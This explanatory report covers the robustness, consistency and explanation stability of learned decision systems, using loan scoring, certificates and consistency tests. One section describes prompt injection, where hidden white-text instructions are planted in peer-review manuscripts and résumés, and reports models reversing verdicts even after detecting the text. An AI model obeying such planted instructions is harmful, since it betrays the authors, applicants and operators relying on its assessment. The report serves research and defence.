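# Robustness and explanation stability of learned decision systems under adversarial probing

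## Decisions, explanations and the people who probe them

A learned decision system is a trained model together with the rule that turns the model's output into a decision about a case. Lenders use such systems to approve loans, and hospitals use them to flag patients. A chess program that picks its moves with a trained network is another example. A training procedure, not a programmer, produces the model's formula by fitting it to past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid. The formula may contain two adjustable numbers or many billions. A person can read a formula with two but not one with billions, so customers, regulators and the system's own builders ask for an explanation to go with the decision.

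The explanation is a second output alongside the decision and has its own faults. Both may change when somebody probes the system. Probing means querying a system repeatedly, or altering its inputs, to learn about its behaviour or change it. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, usually one that should not affect the decision, such as rounding an income figure or adding invisibly faint noise to a scan.

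### One applicant, several explanations

Consider a lender that scores each applicant by

s = 0.6 × savings − 0.8 × debt

and approves the loan when s is above 0. Both inputs are standardised: the lender subtracts the average over its past applicants and divides by the standard deviation, so that 0 means average and 1.0 means one standard deviation above it. An applicant with savings of 1.0 and debt of 0.5 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the lender approves her.

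The lender's decision can be correctly explained in more than one way. The gradient of the score, the rate at which it changes as each input changes, is 0.6 for savings and −0.8 for debt. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, present the gradient as an intuitive measure of each feature's influence. For this lender it is the same for every applicant, so it describes the rule without reflecting her own figures. Multiplying it by her inputs gives 0.6 for savings and −0.4 for debt. These two numbers add up to her score, as the shares in a feature attribution (an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the decision) should. By size, debt ranks first in the gradient and savings ranks first in gradient times input. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures how a further change in savings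 or debt would affect her score, while gradient times input measures how much her present savings and debt contributed to it.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the case would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people who face automated decisions. In their example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For the approved applicant, the explanation states what would have lost her the approval. Her score falls to 0 if her debt rises to 0.75 with the same savings, or if her savings fall to about 0.67 with the same debt. Which change is smallest depends on the measure of distance. Adding up the changes to the two inputs makes the debt change smaller, at 0.25 against 0.33. Measured in a straight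 line, the nearest refusal is at savings of 0.88 and debt of 0.66, a shift of 0.2 spread over both inputs.

Wachter and colleagues prefer the first measure, with each feature scaled by its typical spread, because it tends to yield explanations that change only a few features, which people find easier to follow. They also point out that finding the smallest change that flips a decision is the same computation that produces adversarial perturbations, the tiny changes researchers use to fool image classifiers. Advice to an applicant differs from an attack mostly in whether the altered case could exist.

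Computing the gradient requires access to the model's formula. Two widely used methods need only to query the model on altered inputs. Both produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method explains a decision after the model has made it.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a model's output on a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and presents the weights of a handful of features as the explanation.

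*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of a case one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all orders. It estimates the averages by querying the model on inputs that mix the case's own values with values from other cases.

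When the inputs are independent of one another and the model is linear, Lundberg and Lee show that each SHAP value is the weight times the feature's difference from its average. The averages here are 0, so the applicant's values are (0.6, −0.4), the same as gradient times input. The two methods can disagree when the inputs are correlated. Suppose that applicants with more savings tend to have less debt, with a correlation of −0.5 and bell-shaped distributions. High savings then already suggest low debt, so SHAP's full definition divides the credit differently and gives (0.875, −0.675), even though the formula and the applicant are unchanged. The values still add up to 0.2.

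Explaining a decision by altering its inputs is itself a form of probing, and it can take many model calls. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, computed SHAP values for language models that judged loan applications with 21 features, and needed about 440 calls for each applicant. Many of the altered inputs are also unrealistic. Loan amount and monthly instalment are separate features in those records, so mixing values from different borrowers can produce a large loan with a tiny instalment. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the system receives in use, and the model may not treat them as it treats real applicants.

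A language model can also write out reasons before or after its answer, which is called stated reasoning. AlMarri and colleagues gave three small open models from 2024 the details of an application and asked for a probability of repayment and a brief explanation. For the applicant above, such a model might write that her savings are well above average and her debt is manageable. This is easier to read than (0.6, −0.4), but nothing about how the model generates the text ensures that savings and debt produced the probability. AlMarri and colleagues checked the models' explanations against the SHAP values and found that the two often disagreed.

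A language model may instead describe a decision made by a separate credit model, using that model's score and a list of attributions. Its text is then another post-hoc explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared language models that were given a ranking of features with language models that had to infer one, and concluded that they are best used to describe attributions that an auditor can check.

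### Who probes, and what for

A second applicant has savings of 0.2 and debt of 0.4, and is refused with a score of −0.2. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that debt below 0.15 would have been enough for approval. She can pay off some of the debt or move it for a month to an account the lender does not see, and her score will be the same either way. Wachter and colleagues report that lenders and other operators resist explaining their systems partly because people could game them in this way, and partly to protect trade secrets.

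A competitor wants the trade secret, and one gradient explanation reveals both weights of the loan score. Real models are harder to copy. *SoK* (2026), named with the computer-security shorthand for "systematization of knowledge", reviews 25 core studies in which explanations helped outsiders copy a model, work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or recover private attributes. An outsider who sees only decisions may still be able to carry out these attacks by building explanations from queries.

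An auditor probes a system to find out whether it treats people properly. In a small example, Wachter and colleagues trained a network on records of American law students to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then searched for counterfactuals, the nearest cases with an average predicted grade. At first the search returned impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 when race could only be 0 or 1. Once they restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for the black students in their examples changed race to white, which is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. If race had not changed, that would have been weak evidence that the predictions did not depend on it, since a counterfactual picks out only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

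Researchers probe a model to learn what it has picked up from its data. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It classified new pictures by the background and ignored the animal. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small and the flaw was planted, but the experiment shows that explanations can help people find a fault, as they hope, when more than half of them had missed it from the predictions alone.

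All of these people rely on the operator, the firm or agency that runs the system, for an honest explanation. But the operator can also be the adversary. It often chooses the explanation method, may control what the auditor sees, and has reasons to want its decisions to look good.

### Where an attack can enter

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a different survey with the same opening word, sort attacks on explained systems by what the attacker can touch.

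In input manipulation, the attacker changes only the case being decided. The change must usually be small or limited to the part of the input that the attacker controls. An applicant, for example, controls what she writes on the form but not her repayment history.

In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model's weights or substitutes another model. To avoid notice, the attacker must ensure that the altered model is about as accurate as the original or agrees with it on nearly every case. Otherwise it would fail pre-deployment tests.

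System manipulation can alter any part of the system, including the link between the model and its explanations. An operator can keep using a biased model to make decisions but generate the explanations from a less biased one. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that the decisions can then be identical to the original model's, because that model still makes them. An auditor who compares decisions from before and after the manipulation will see no difference.

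Attacks can also be sorted by whether they change the decision, the explanation or both. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, altered photographs in a single step, without access to the classifier's weights, so that the explanation changed markedly while the predicted class stayed the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, used full knowledge of the model and the explanation method to perturb a heart trace so that its classification changed from normal to abnormal, while the explanation stayed on a stretch of the trace they had chosen beforehand. Checking only whether the explanation was stable would have missed this attack, and Wang and colleagues conclude that explanation stability is a misleading proxy for robust decisions.

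The loan score can illustrate each combination in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme. Three of the four rows use the same perturbation, which raises the first applicant's debt from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers her score from 0.2 to −0.04, across the decision boundary.

| Attack | Decision | Explanation | On the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | altered | ignored | Debt rises to 0.8 and the lender refuses; nobody looks at an explanation |
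| Explanation-preserving | altered | preserved | Same change, explained by the gradient: (0.6, −0.8) before and after |
| Prediction-preserving | preserved | altered | The lender still approves, but reports attributions from a different formula |
| Dual | altered | altered | Same change, explained by gradient times input: (0.6, −0.4) becomes (0.6, −0.64) |

An intervention that preserves both the decision and the explanation does not count as an attack in this scheme. The second and fourth rows differ only in the explanation method, so whether an explanation survives an attack depends partly on the method used to compute it.

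### Five properties

A decision is robust if no perturbation of a stated kind and size changes it. The first applicant's approval is robust to any change in debt smaller than 0.25, but a change of 0.3 overturns it.

Consistency means that repeated, equivalent or logically related queries get compatible decisions. For example, a lender should not change its decision because the form lists debt before savings. If it approves one applicant, it should also approve another with the same debt and more savings.

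Explanation stability means that similar inputs with the same decision get similar explanations. The decision must be the same because, as Noppel and Wressnegger argue, a changed decision raises a different question. For example, if a lender's decision changes from approval to refusal, the question changes from why the lender approved to why it refused.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, so an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

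Sound reasoning means that the decision depends on considerations that bear on the case, in the way they bear on it.

Papers use these terms differently. Noppel and Wressnegger found that different authors used the same phrase about robust explanations to mean different requirements. In Lundberg and Lee, "consistency" is a condition on attributions. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's SHAP value must not fall.

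A system can have the first four properties and still lack sound reasoning. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model on 9,847 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The model adds up one readable term for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its asthma term lowers the predicted risk. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. The term is therefore misleading for deciding who can safely stay at home, since the lower death rate depended on that care.

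A model of this kind could easily be both robust and stable, though Caruana and colleagues did not test theirs for either. If an asthmatic patient's predicted risk falls far below the threshold for admission, a small error in her temperature or blood pressure does not change the decision. The formula is fixed, so the same record gets the same answer on every query. The explanation is the list of terms that the model adds up, so it is faithful by construction, and a very similar patient can get much the same list. Even with this robustness and stability, the hospital would send the asthmatic patient home when it ought to admit her.

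A team in the 1990s had already found the asthma pattern, a lower predicted risk for asthmatics, in a readable set of rules fitted to data from pneumonia patients. They reasoned that their neural networks, their most accurate models, must have learned it too, and they didn't use the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Switching the asthma field on and off would have revealed the pattern in any of these models, but recognizing it as a mistake requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

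## Robustness: does the decision survive the worst small change?

Robustness is a worst-case property. A decision is robust at size ε if no perturbation of that size or smaller changes it, so a single reversal shows that the decision is not robust, even if a million other perturbations leave it unchanged.

Whether a decision is robust to changes of a given size depends on how size is measured. For a linear rule such as the loan score, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from a case to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the first applicant, that is 0.2 / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.2. If savings and debt can instead each change by up to t, the worst combination lowers savings by t and raises debt by t. This takes 1.4t off her score, so she loses the approval at t = 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.143. Her approval is robust at size 0.15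 by the first measure but not by the second. The lender should use the second measure if it is worried that its records of savings and debt may each be slightly off.

### Searching for the worst case

Making many random changes and counting how many reverse the decision overstates robustness. The applicant is only 0.2 from the boundary, so some changes of length 0.25 reverse the approval, but about four in five random changes of that length do not, because they point too far away from the worst direction.

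Random tests become much less likely to find a reversal as the number of features grows. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 features with a linear rule whose weight vector also has length 1, and an applicant again clears the threshold by 0.2. The worst change of length 0.25 lowers her score by 0.25, enough to reverse the decision. A typical random change of the same length moves her score by only about 0.008. Reversing the decision would take a random change about 25 standard deviations from the mean, so a tester could try random changes for years without finding one that does.

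An attacker who knows the formula can lower the score fastest by moving the inputs against its gradient. For the loan score, a single step reaches the boundary. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the attacker computes it at the current input, takes a small step against it, trims the total change if it exceeds ε, and repeats until the decision changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual attacks on classifiers as variants of this search. The search works much like training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. An attacker who can only query the system can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the inputs and observing how the score changes.

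Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. In an early case from 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could help a spammer find words that would get a message past another. Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated gradient-based attacks on several kinds of classifier around 2013, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon did the same for deep image networks.

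Finding a reversal proves that the decision is not robust, but failing to find one proves much less, since a better search might succeed. This limits what tests can show about adversarial training, a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called it the most successful empirical defence to date, but pointed out that a test can show only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. Stronger attacks had already broken many other defences that looked good when their inventors tested them.

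### Proving robustness with noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the output. The distance formula for the loan score is already a certificate. A large neural network has no such formula. Methods that determine exactly whether a perturbation within the stated size can change the output had not scaled beyond medium-sized networks when Cohen and colleagues wrote. Other methods track the range of values each layer could produce, but they need a lot of memory and restrict how the developer can build the network.

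Randomised smoothing produces a robustness certificate without analysing the network's internals. The operator makes many copies of an input and adds random bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every feature of each copy. The original classifier labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label. This procedure is a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the original.

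Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with a straight-line length below r can change the smoothed decision, where

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

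When an attacker moves the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new clouds. If the move is short compared with σ, they overlap heavily, so the vote cannot shift far, whatever the classifier. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. In the two-class example above, a move of 0.3 would cut this classifier's winning share from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a move of 0.64 would cut it to one half, where the decision can change. Any other classifier with the same starting share would keep at least as large a share after the same move.

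The loan score has a flat boundary, so the bound is exact. With σ = 0.5, the lender approves about 65.5% of the noisy copies of the first applicant. Φ⁻¹(0.655) is about 0.4, so the bound is r = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the distance formula gives.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, then set pB to one minus that bound. The procedure issued a certificate only if the lower bound was above one half, and the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1%. The procedure took 110 seconds per photograph.

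On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3.0. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of one pixel value from black to white, or of 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each out of 255. Larger certificates need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The classifier that did best at radius 0.5 got 67% of unaltered images right, while the one that did best at radius 3.0 got 44%.

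### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance from the submitted input to the nearest change of decision, which does not indicate whether someone had already tampered with that input.

In the loan example, an applicant with savings of 1.0 and debt of 1.0 scores −0.2, so the lender should refuse her. If she hides half of her debt, her figures match the first applicant's, and the lender approves her false application with the same certified radius of 0.2. An attacker can also aim for a large certified radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius around the altered input within which the classifier is certified to keep returning the wrong class.

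A certificate also does not show that the classifier is good. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that picks the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5 and two classes, the formula gives every input a radius of about 0.34, even though the decisions are worthless.

The attacker may also measure the size of a change differently from the defender. Cullen and colleagues work out how much of a certificate's guarantee still holds under a different measure. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them at once, a straight-line certificate of 0.5 guarantees protection only while each change stays below 0.5 / √150,528, or about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Rotating the photograph may move it far outside the certified distance while a person still sees the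 same object. An attacker who can read the certificates also learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues would show them only to people with trusted access to the model.

A certificate can rule out a successful attack, though not an attempted one, if the operator knows how far an attacker could have moved the input. If an input arrives with a certified radius of r, and the attacker could only have moved it by less than r, then the honest input lies inside the certified region and gets the same decision. The applicant who hid her debt got through because she changed the reported amount by 0.5, which is more than the radius of 0.2. She could not have done so if the lender had checked debts against bank records to within 0.1. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the operator knows a limit on the attacker, but add that the decision may still be wrong.

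Much therefore depends on whether anything enforces that limit. A lender can enforce a limit by verifying documents, but a website that accepts photographs from strangers mostly can't, because they can upload anything.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree that a certificate can improve security, but expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other safeguards. This prediction about operators' behaviour is a reason to describe certificates more carefully. It is a weaker reason to do without them, because defences without proofs have often failed.

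### Text planted in documents

Language models now screen job applications, grade essays and review manuscripts, but no measure of distance captures what a "small" change to these texts should mean. Inserting the word "not" can reverse a document's meaning, while rewriting every sentence can preserve it. Whether the verdict stays the same after a rewrite that preserves meaning is a question of consistency. An attacker also doesn't need to keep the change small if nobody will see it.

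The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model is meant to assess. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and the document together as text, and may follow a sentence in the document as if the operator had written it. The attacker can hide the instruction from human readers by putting it in white letters on a white page, since the model still receives the text.

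*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness in simulated medical peer review. The researchers took 180 manuscripts in critical care and cardiology, half preprints and half published in journals, and removed anything that showed which was which. Four commercial models reviewed each manuscript and recommended acceptance or rejection. The researchers then hid a short text in the manuscript that pushed for the opposite verdict, and had the models review it again. In a third round, they kept the hidden text but told the models to disregard and report any recommendation found inside the manuscript.

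| Model | Verdict reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Hidden text recognised after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

The verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases overall (84.4%), and in 76.8% of cases with the warning. DeepSeek-V3 detected the hidden text in most manuscripts but still gave the reversed verdict almost every time, so a model's ability to detect an attack is poor evidence that the attack won't change its decision.

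Each model in the study reviewed each manuscript only once per round, and the researchers did not repeat the first round without hidden text, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation could explain more of the result for Claude than for DeepSeek, which accepted 177 of the 180 manuscripts in the first round and then rejected all 177.

Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning made no meaningful difference, but it may have helped somewhat against hidden text arguing for acceptance, the kind a dishonest author would be more likely to use. Such text succeeded in 58 of 77 cases without the warning and in 31 with it, though these numbers are small. Most of the hidden texts argued for rejection, because the models initially accepted most manuscripts. Those texts succeeded in 550 of 643 cases without the warning and in 522 with it.

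*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that supplies the missing repeated runs. It used versions of one urology paper with and without deliberate flaws, and ran every condition 30 times on three small commercial models. Under a neutral prompt, hidden praise raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100%. It also reduced the share of reviews that found all of the planted flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%. Asking for strict criticism did not help two of the models. The third still almost never recommended acceptance, but it gave higher scores and asked only for minor revisions. Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced.

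The effect of planted text varies widely. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), it raised essay grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, under a simple grading prompt with no protection. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), it raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. An average rating and a reversed verdict are different measures, and a reviewer that already gives high ratings has less room to raise them. A high rate in one system does not predict the rate in another, so operators have to test their own systems.

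Hiring systems face the same attack, and defences have had mixed results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on résumés containing planted instructions. The best-known defence they tested warns the model that the résumé is untrusted and replaces its spaces with a marker character, so that every line looks different from the operator's instructions. They report that separating résumé text from instructions cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. That reduction can't hold for every model, because Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following planted instructions in marked text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone was enough.

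*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Some kinds of attack on its résumé screeners succeeded more than 80% of the time. Defensive wording in the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% but raised false rejections of honest applicants by 12.5%. Adding a specially trained defence brought the reduction in attacks to 26.3%. One attack adds invented work experience to the résumé. Marking off the résumé text does little to stop this, because the model is supposed to treat experience as evidence. As with the hidden debt, somebody needs to check the facts.

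Defences that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who adapt to the defence, and Roy and colleagues did not test against such attackers.

### Attack or malfunction

When a system makes a bad decision, the operator may not be able to tell whether anyone attacked it. If the first applicant's record shows a debt of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cause could be a clerk's typing error or forgery. Planted text leaves a sentence an investigator can find, but a faint change to an image may look like camera noise.

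*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study that Britain's Foreign Office commissioned from RAND's European arm, examines five scenarios of attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure. It finds that states may struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction of a fragile model, and to work out who was responsible. Both difficulties could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. A government might blame a rival for a fault in its own software, or dismiss a real attack as a fault.

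It is less clear how often attacks will be the true cause. In an earlier RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military detection systems. They judged many of them infeasible because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no practical way to deliver the altered input. If that still holds, a missed object is more likely to be a malfunction than an attack, but a commander in a crisis may be unwilling to assume so. RAND recommends that governments review serious incidents to establish their causes, share what they learn with allies, and agree in advance on channels for talking to adversaries.

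## Consistency: do equivalent cases get the same decision?

People can often agree that two texts describe the same case, even without a measure of distance between the texts. A consistency test relies on that agreement. The tester queries a system on several versions of a case, or on several cases whose answers constrain one another, and counts how often the decisions conflict, without needing to know the right decision. The versions usually differ in ordinary ways, such as a rewording or a typing error, so a system that passes may still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst version.

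A system is consistent across repeated runs if it gives the same text the same decision every time. A fixed formula such as the loan score always does this. A language model may approve a form on Monday and refuse the same form on Tuesday, because it usually picks each word partly at random. The operator sets the degree of randomness with a parameter called the temperature.

A system is consistent across rewordings and orderings if its decision stays the same under changes that carry no information about the case, such as a synonym or a different order of answer options. If the decision changes, something irrelevant is affecting it. A system is consistent across framings if its decision stays the same when the emphasis changes, such as when a loan applicant's 90% chance of repaying is described as a 10% chance of defaulting. Framings are harder to test because a change of emphasis sometimes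 does carry information.

A test of consistency across logically related questions checks whether a system's answers to different questions fit together, such as its answers about two loan applicants who differ only in their savings. The test can expose a mistake even when the system answers each question the same way every time. Related checks compare a model's answer with its later assessment of that answer, or with the reasons it gives.

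Suppose a lender has a language model judge 100 applicants under two wordings of the same instructions. The model approves 82 applicants under both wordings and refuses 2 under both. Of the other 16, it approves 8 only under the first wording and 8 only under the second. If each applicant has one right decision, the model judged each of those 16 wrongly at least once, so at least 16 of its 200 decisions (8%) are wrong. The error rate could be higher, because the model could also be wrong about any of the 84 applicants it judged the same way both times.

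### Measures of agreement

The flip rate in this example is 16%, so raw agreement is 84%. That sounds respectable, but the model approves 90 applicants under each wording. Two lenders who each approved 90% of applicants by lot would agree on about 82% of them, because both would approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would refuse 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

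κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because, of the 10 applicants the model refuses under the first wording, it refuses only 2 under the second. If it had instead approved 42 applicants under both wordings, refused 42 under both and changed its decision on the other 16, eight in each direction, raw agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. An operator needs both numbers, since the flip rate gives the share of applicants affected and kappa measures how consistently the model picks out the same applicants.

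Some of the 16 flips may be unrelated to the wording. Suppose the lender runs the first wording again and 6 decisions change. Subtracting this repetition rate from the flip rate leaves 10 percentage points that the new wording may explain. The subtraction is fair only if both rates are measured the same way, here by comparing one run with another.

When a case has more than two versions, a tester can use modal agreement, the share of versions that get the most common decision. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put each four-option question to a language model with the options in all 24 possible orders. If a model picks the same answer in 18 of them, its modal agreement is 75%.

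When testers do know the right answers, they can count a case as correct only if the model gets every version right. Zheng and colleagues apply this rule to models that judge which of two texts is better, giving credit only if the model picks the better text in both orders. A judge that always picks the text listed first has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but scores 0 on this measure. One that picks at random would score about 25%. For four-option questions, Zheng and colleagues use a milder rule and give credit if the model's most common answer over the 24 orders of the options is right.

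Flip rates miss changes that are too small to alter a decision. If the system outputs probabilities, these changes can be measured with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities. Suppose the lender's model gives approval 0.55, referral 0.30 and refusal 0.15 under one wording, and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 under another. The distance is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, although approval is the most likely decision under both wordings.

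### The same dilemma, told differently

Moral judgments have no answer key, so they suit a test of consistency. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers decide who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. A fifth model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the core conflict.

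van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict, leaving the post alone.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as different weather or one sentence fewer | 7.5% |
| Added cue meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Post retold in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the part of the input reserved for the operator | 22.5% |
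| No request for a verdict at all | 55.0% |

When the models judged the original post three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits largely changed verdicts no more often than repetition would. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs, while the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three. If repeated runs produce only two different verdicts for a post, the comparable repetition rate is between a third and two thirds of 8.3%, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. The small edits may therefore have had a slight effect beyond that of repetition.

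By either calculation, retelling the post had a much larger effect than repetition. The retold versions also dropped the forum's jargon, so the change of voice may not explain the whole effect. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator, so most were more than minor adjustments.

The last three rows come from a separate, smaller sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, so the table probably exaggerates the effect of the instructions relative to retelling the post. The 55% also includes classification errors, because a model had to sort free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample of that advice agreed on only 66% of it. But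 the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when nobody asked for a verdict, which is a large drop to attribute to sorting errors.

An operator can find some of the fragile cases in advance by repeating the query. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times on each model and measured how much the verdicts varied. They estimated that rewording was roughly twice as likely to change the verdict on posts with a lot of variation as on posts with little. The correlation between this variation and flips after rewording ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. If the lower figures are right, repetition will miss many fragile cases. Of the dilemmas, 37.9% kept the same verdict after the small edits but got a different one when retold in a neutral first or third person.

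Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Korean-language decision problems to 26 models and also fed each model's earlier output back to it. In that second test, flip rates ranged from 1% to 85% across models. Having the model sort the input into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding cut the average for newer models from 38.5% to 6.9%. The paper is a preprint, and Lee and Park used their own measures and do not claim that the more consistent decisions were better.

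Two versions of a case don't always clearly deserve the same verdict. In one of the Reddit posts, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea when it tended to set off her anxiety. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The new sentence doesn't change what he did, but a human reader might also take it as a sign that he had dismissed her complaint.

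### Gains, losses and hardship stories

Probabilities allow a cleaner test, because a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding mean the same thing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone considers a serious step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. They set the odds at four levels, worded them as a chance of either success or failure, and asked seven models to recommend yes, no or uncertain.

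The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. How much this matters depends on the rule that turns the output into a decision. If a clinic sends every "uncertain" case to a doctor, a patient whose form states the failure rate may not get that review.

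Random variation explains only a small part of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in conversational language and ran each version three times. Decisions differed 7.1% of the time between two runs of the same version, and 34.3% of the time between a success version and a failure version. Both figures compare single runs, so they can be subtracted directly, which leaves about 27 percentage points attributable to the framing.

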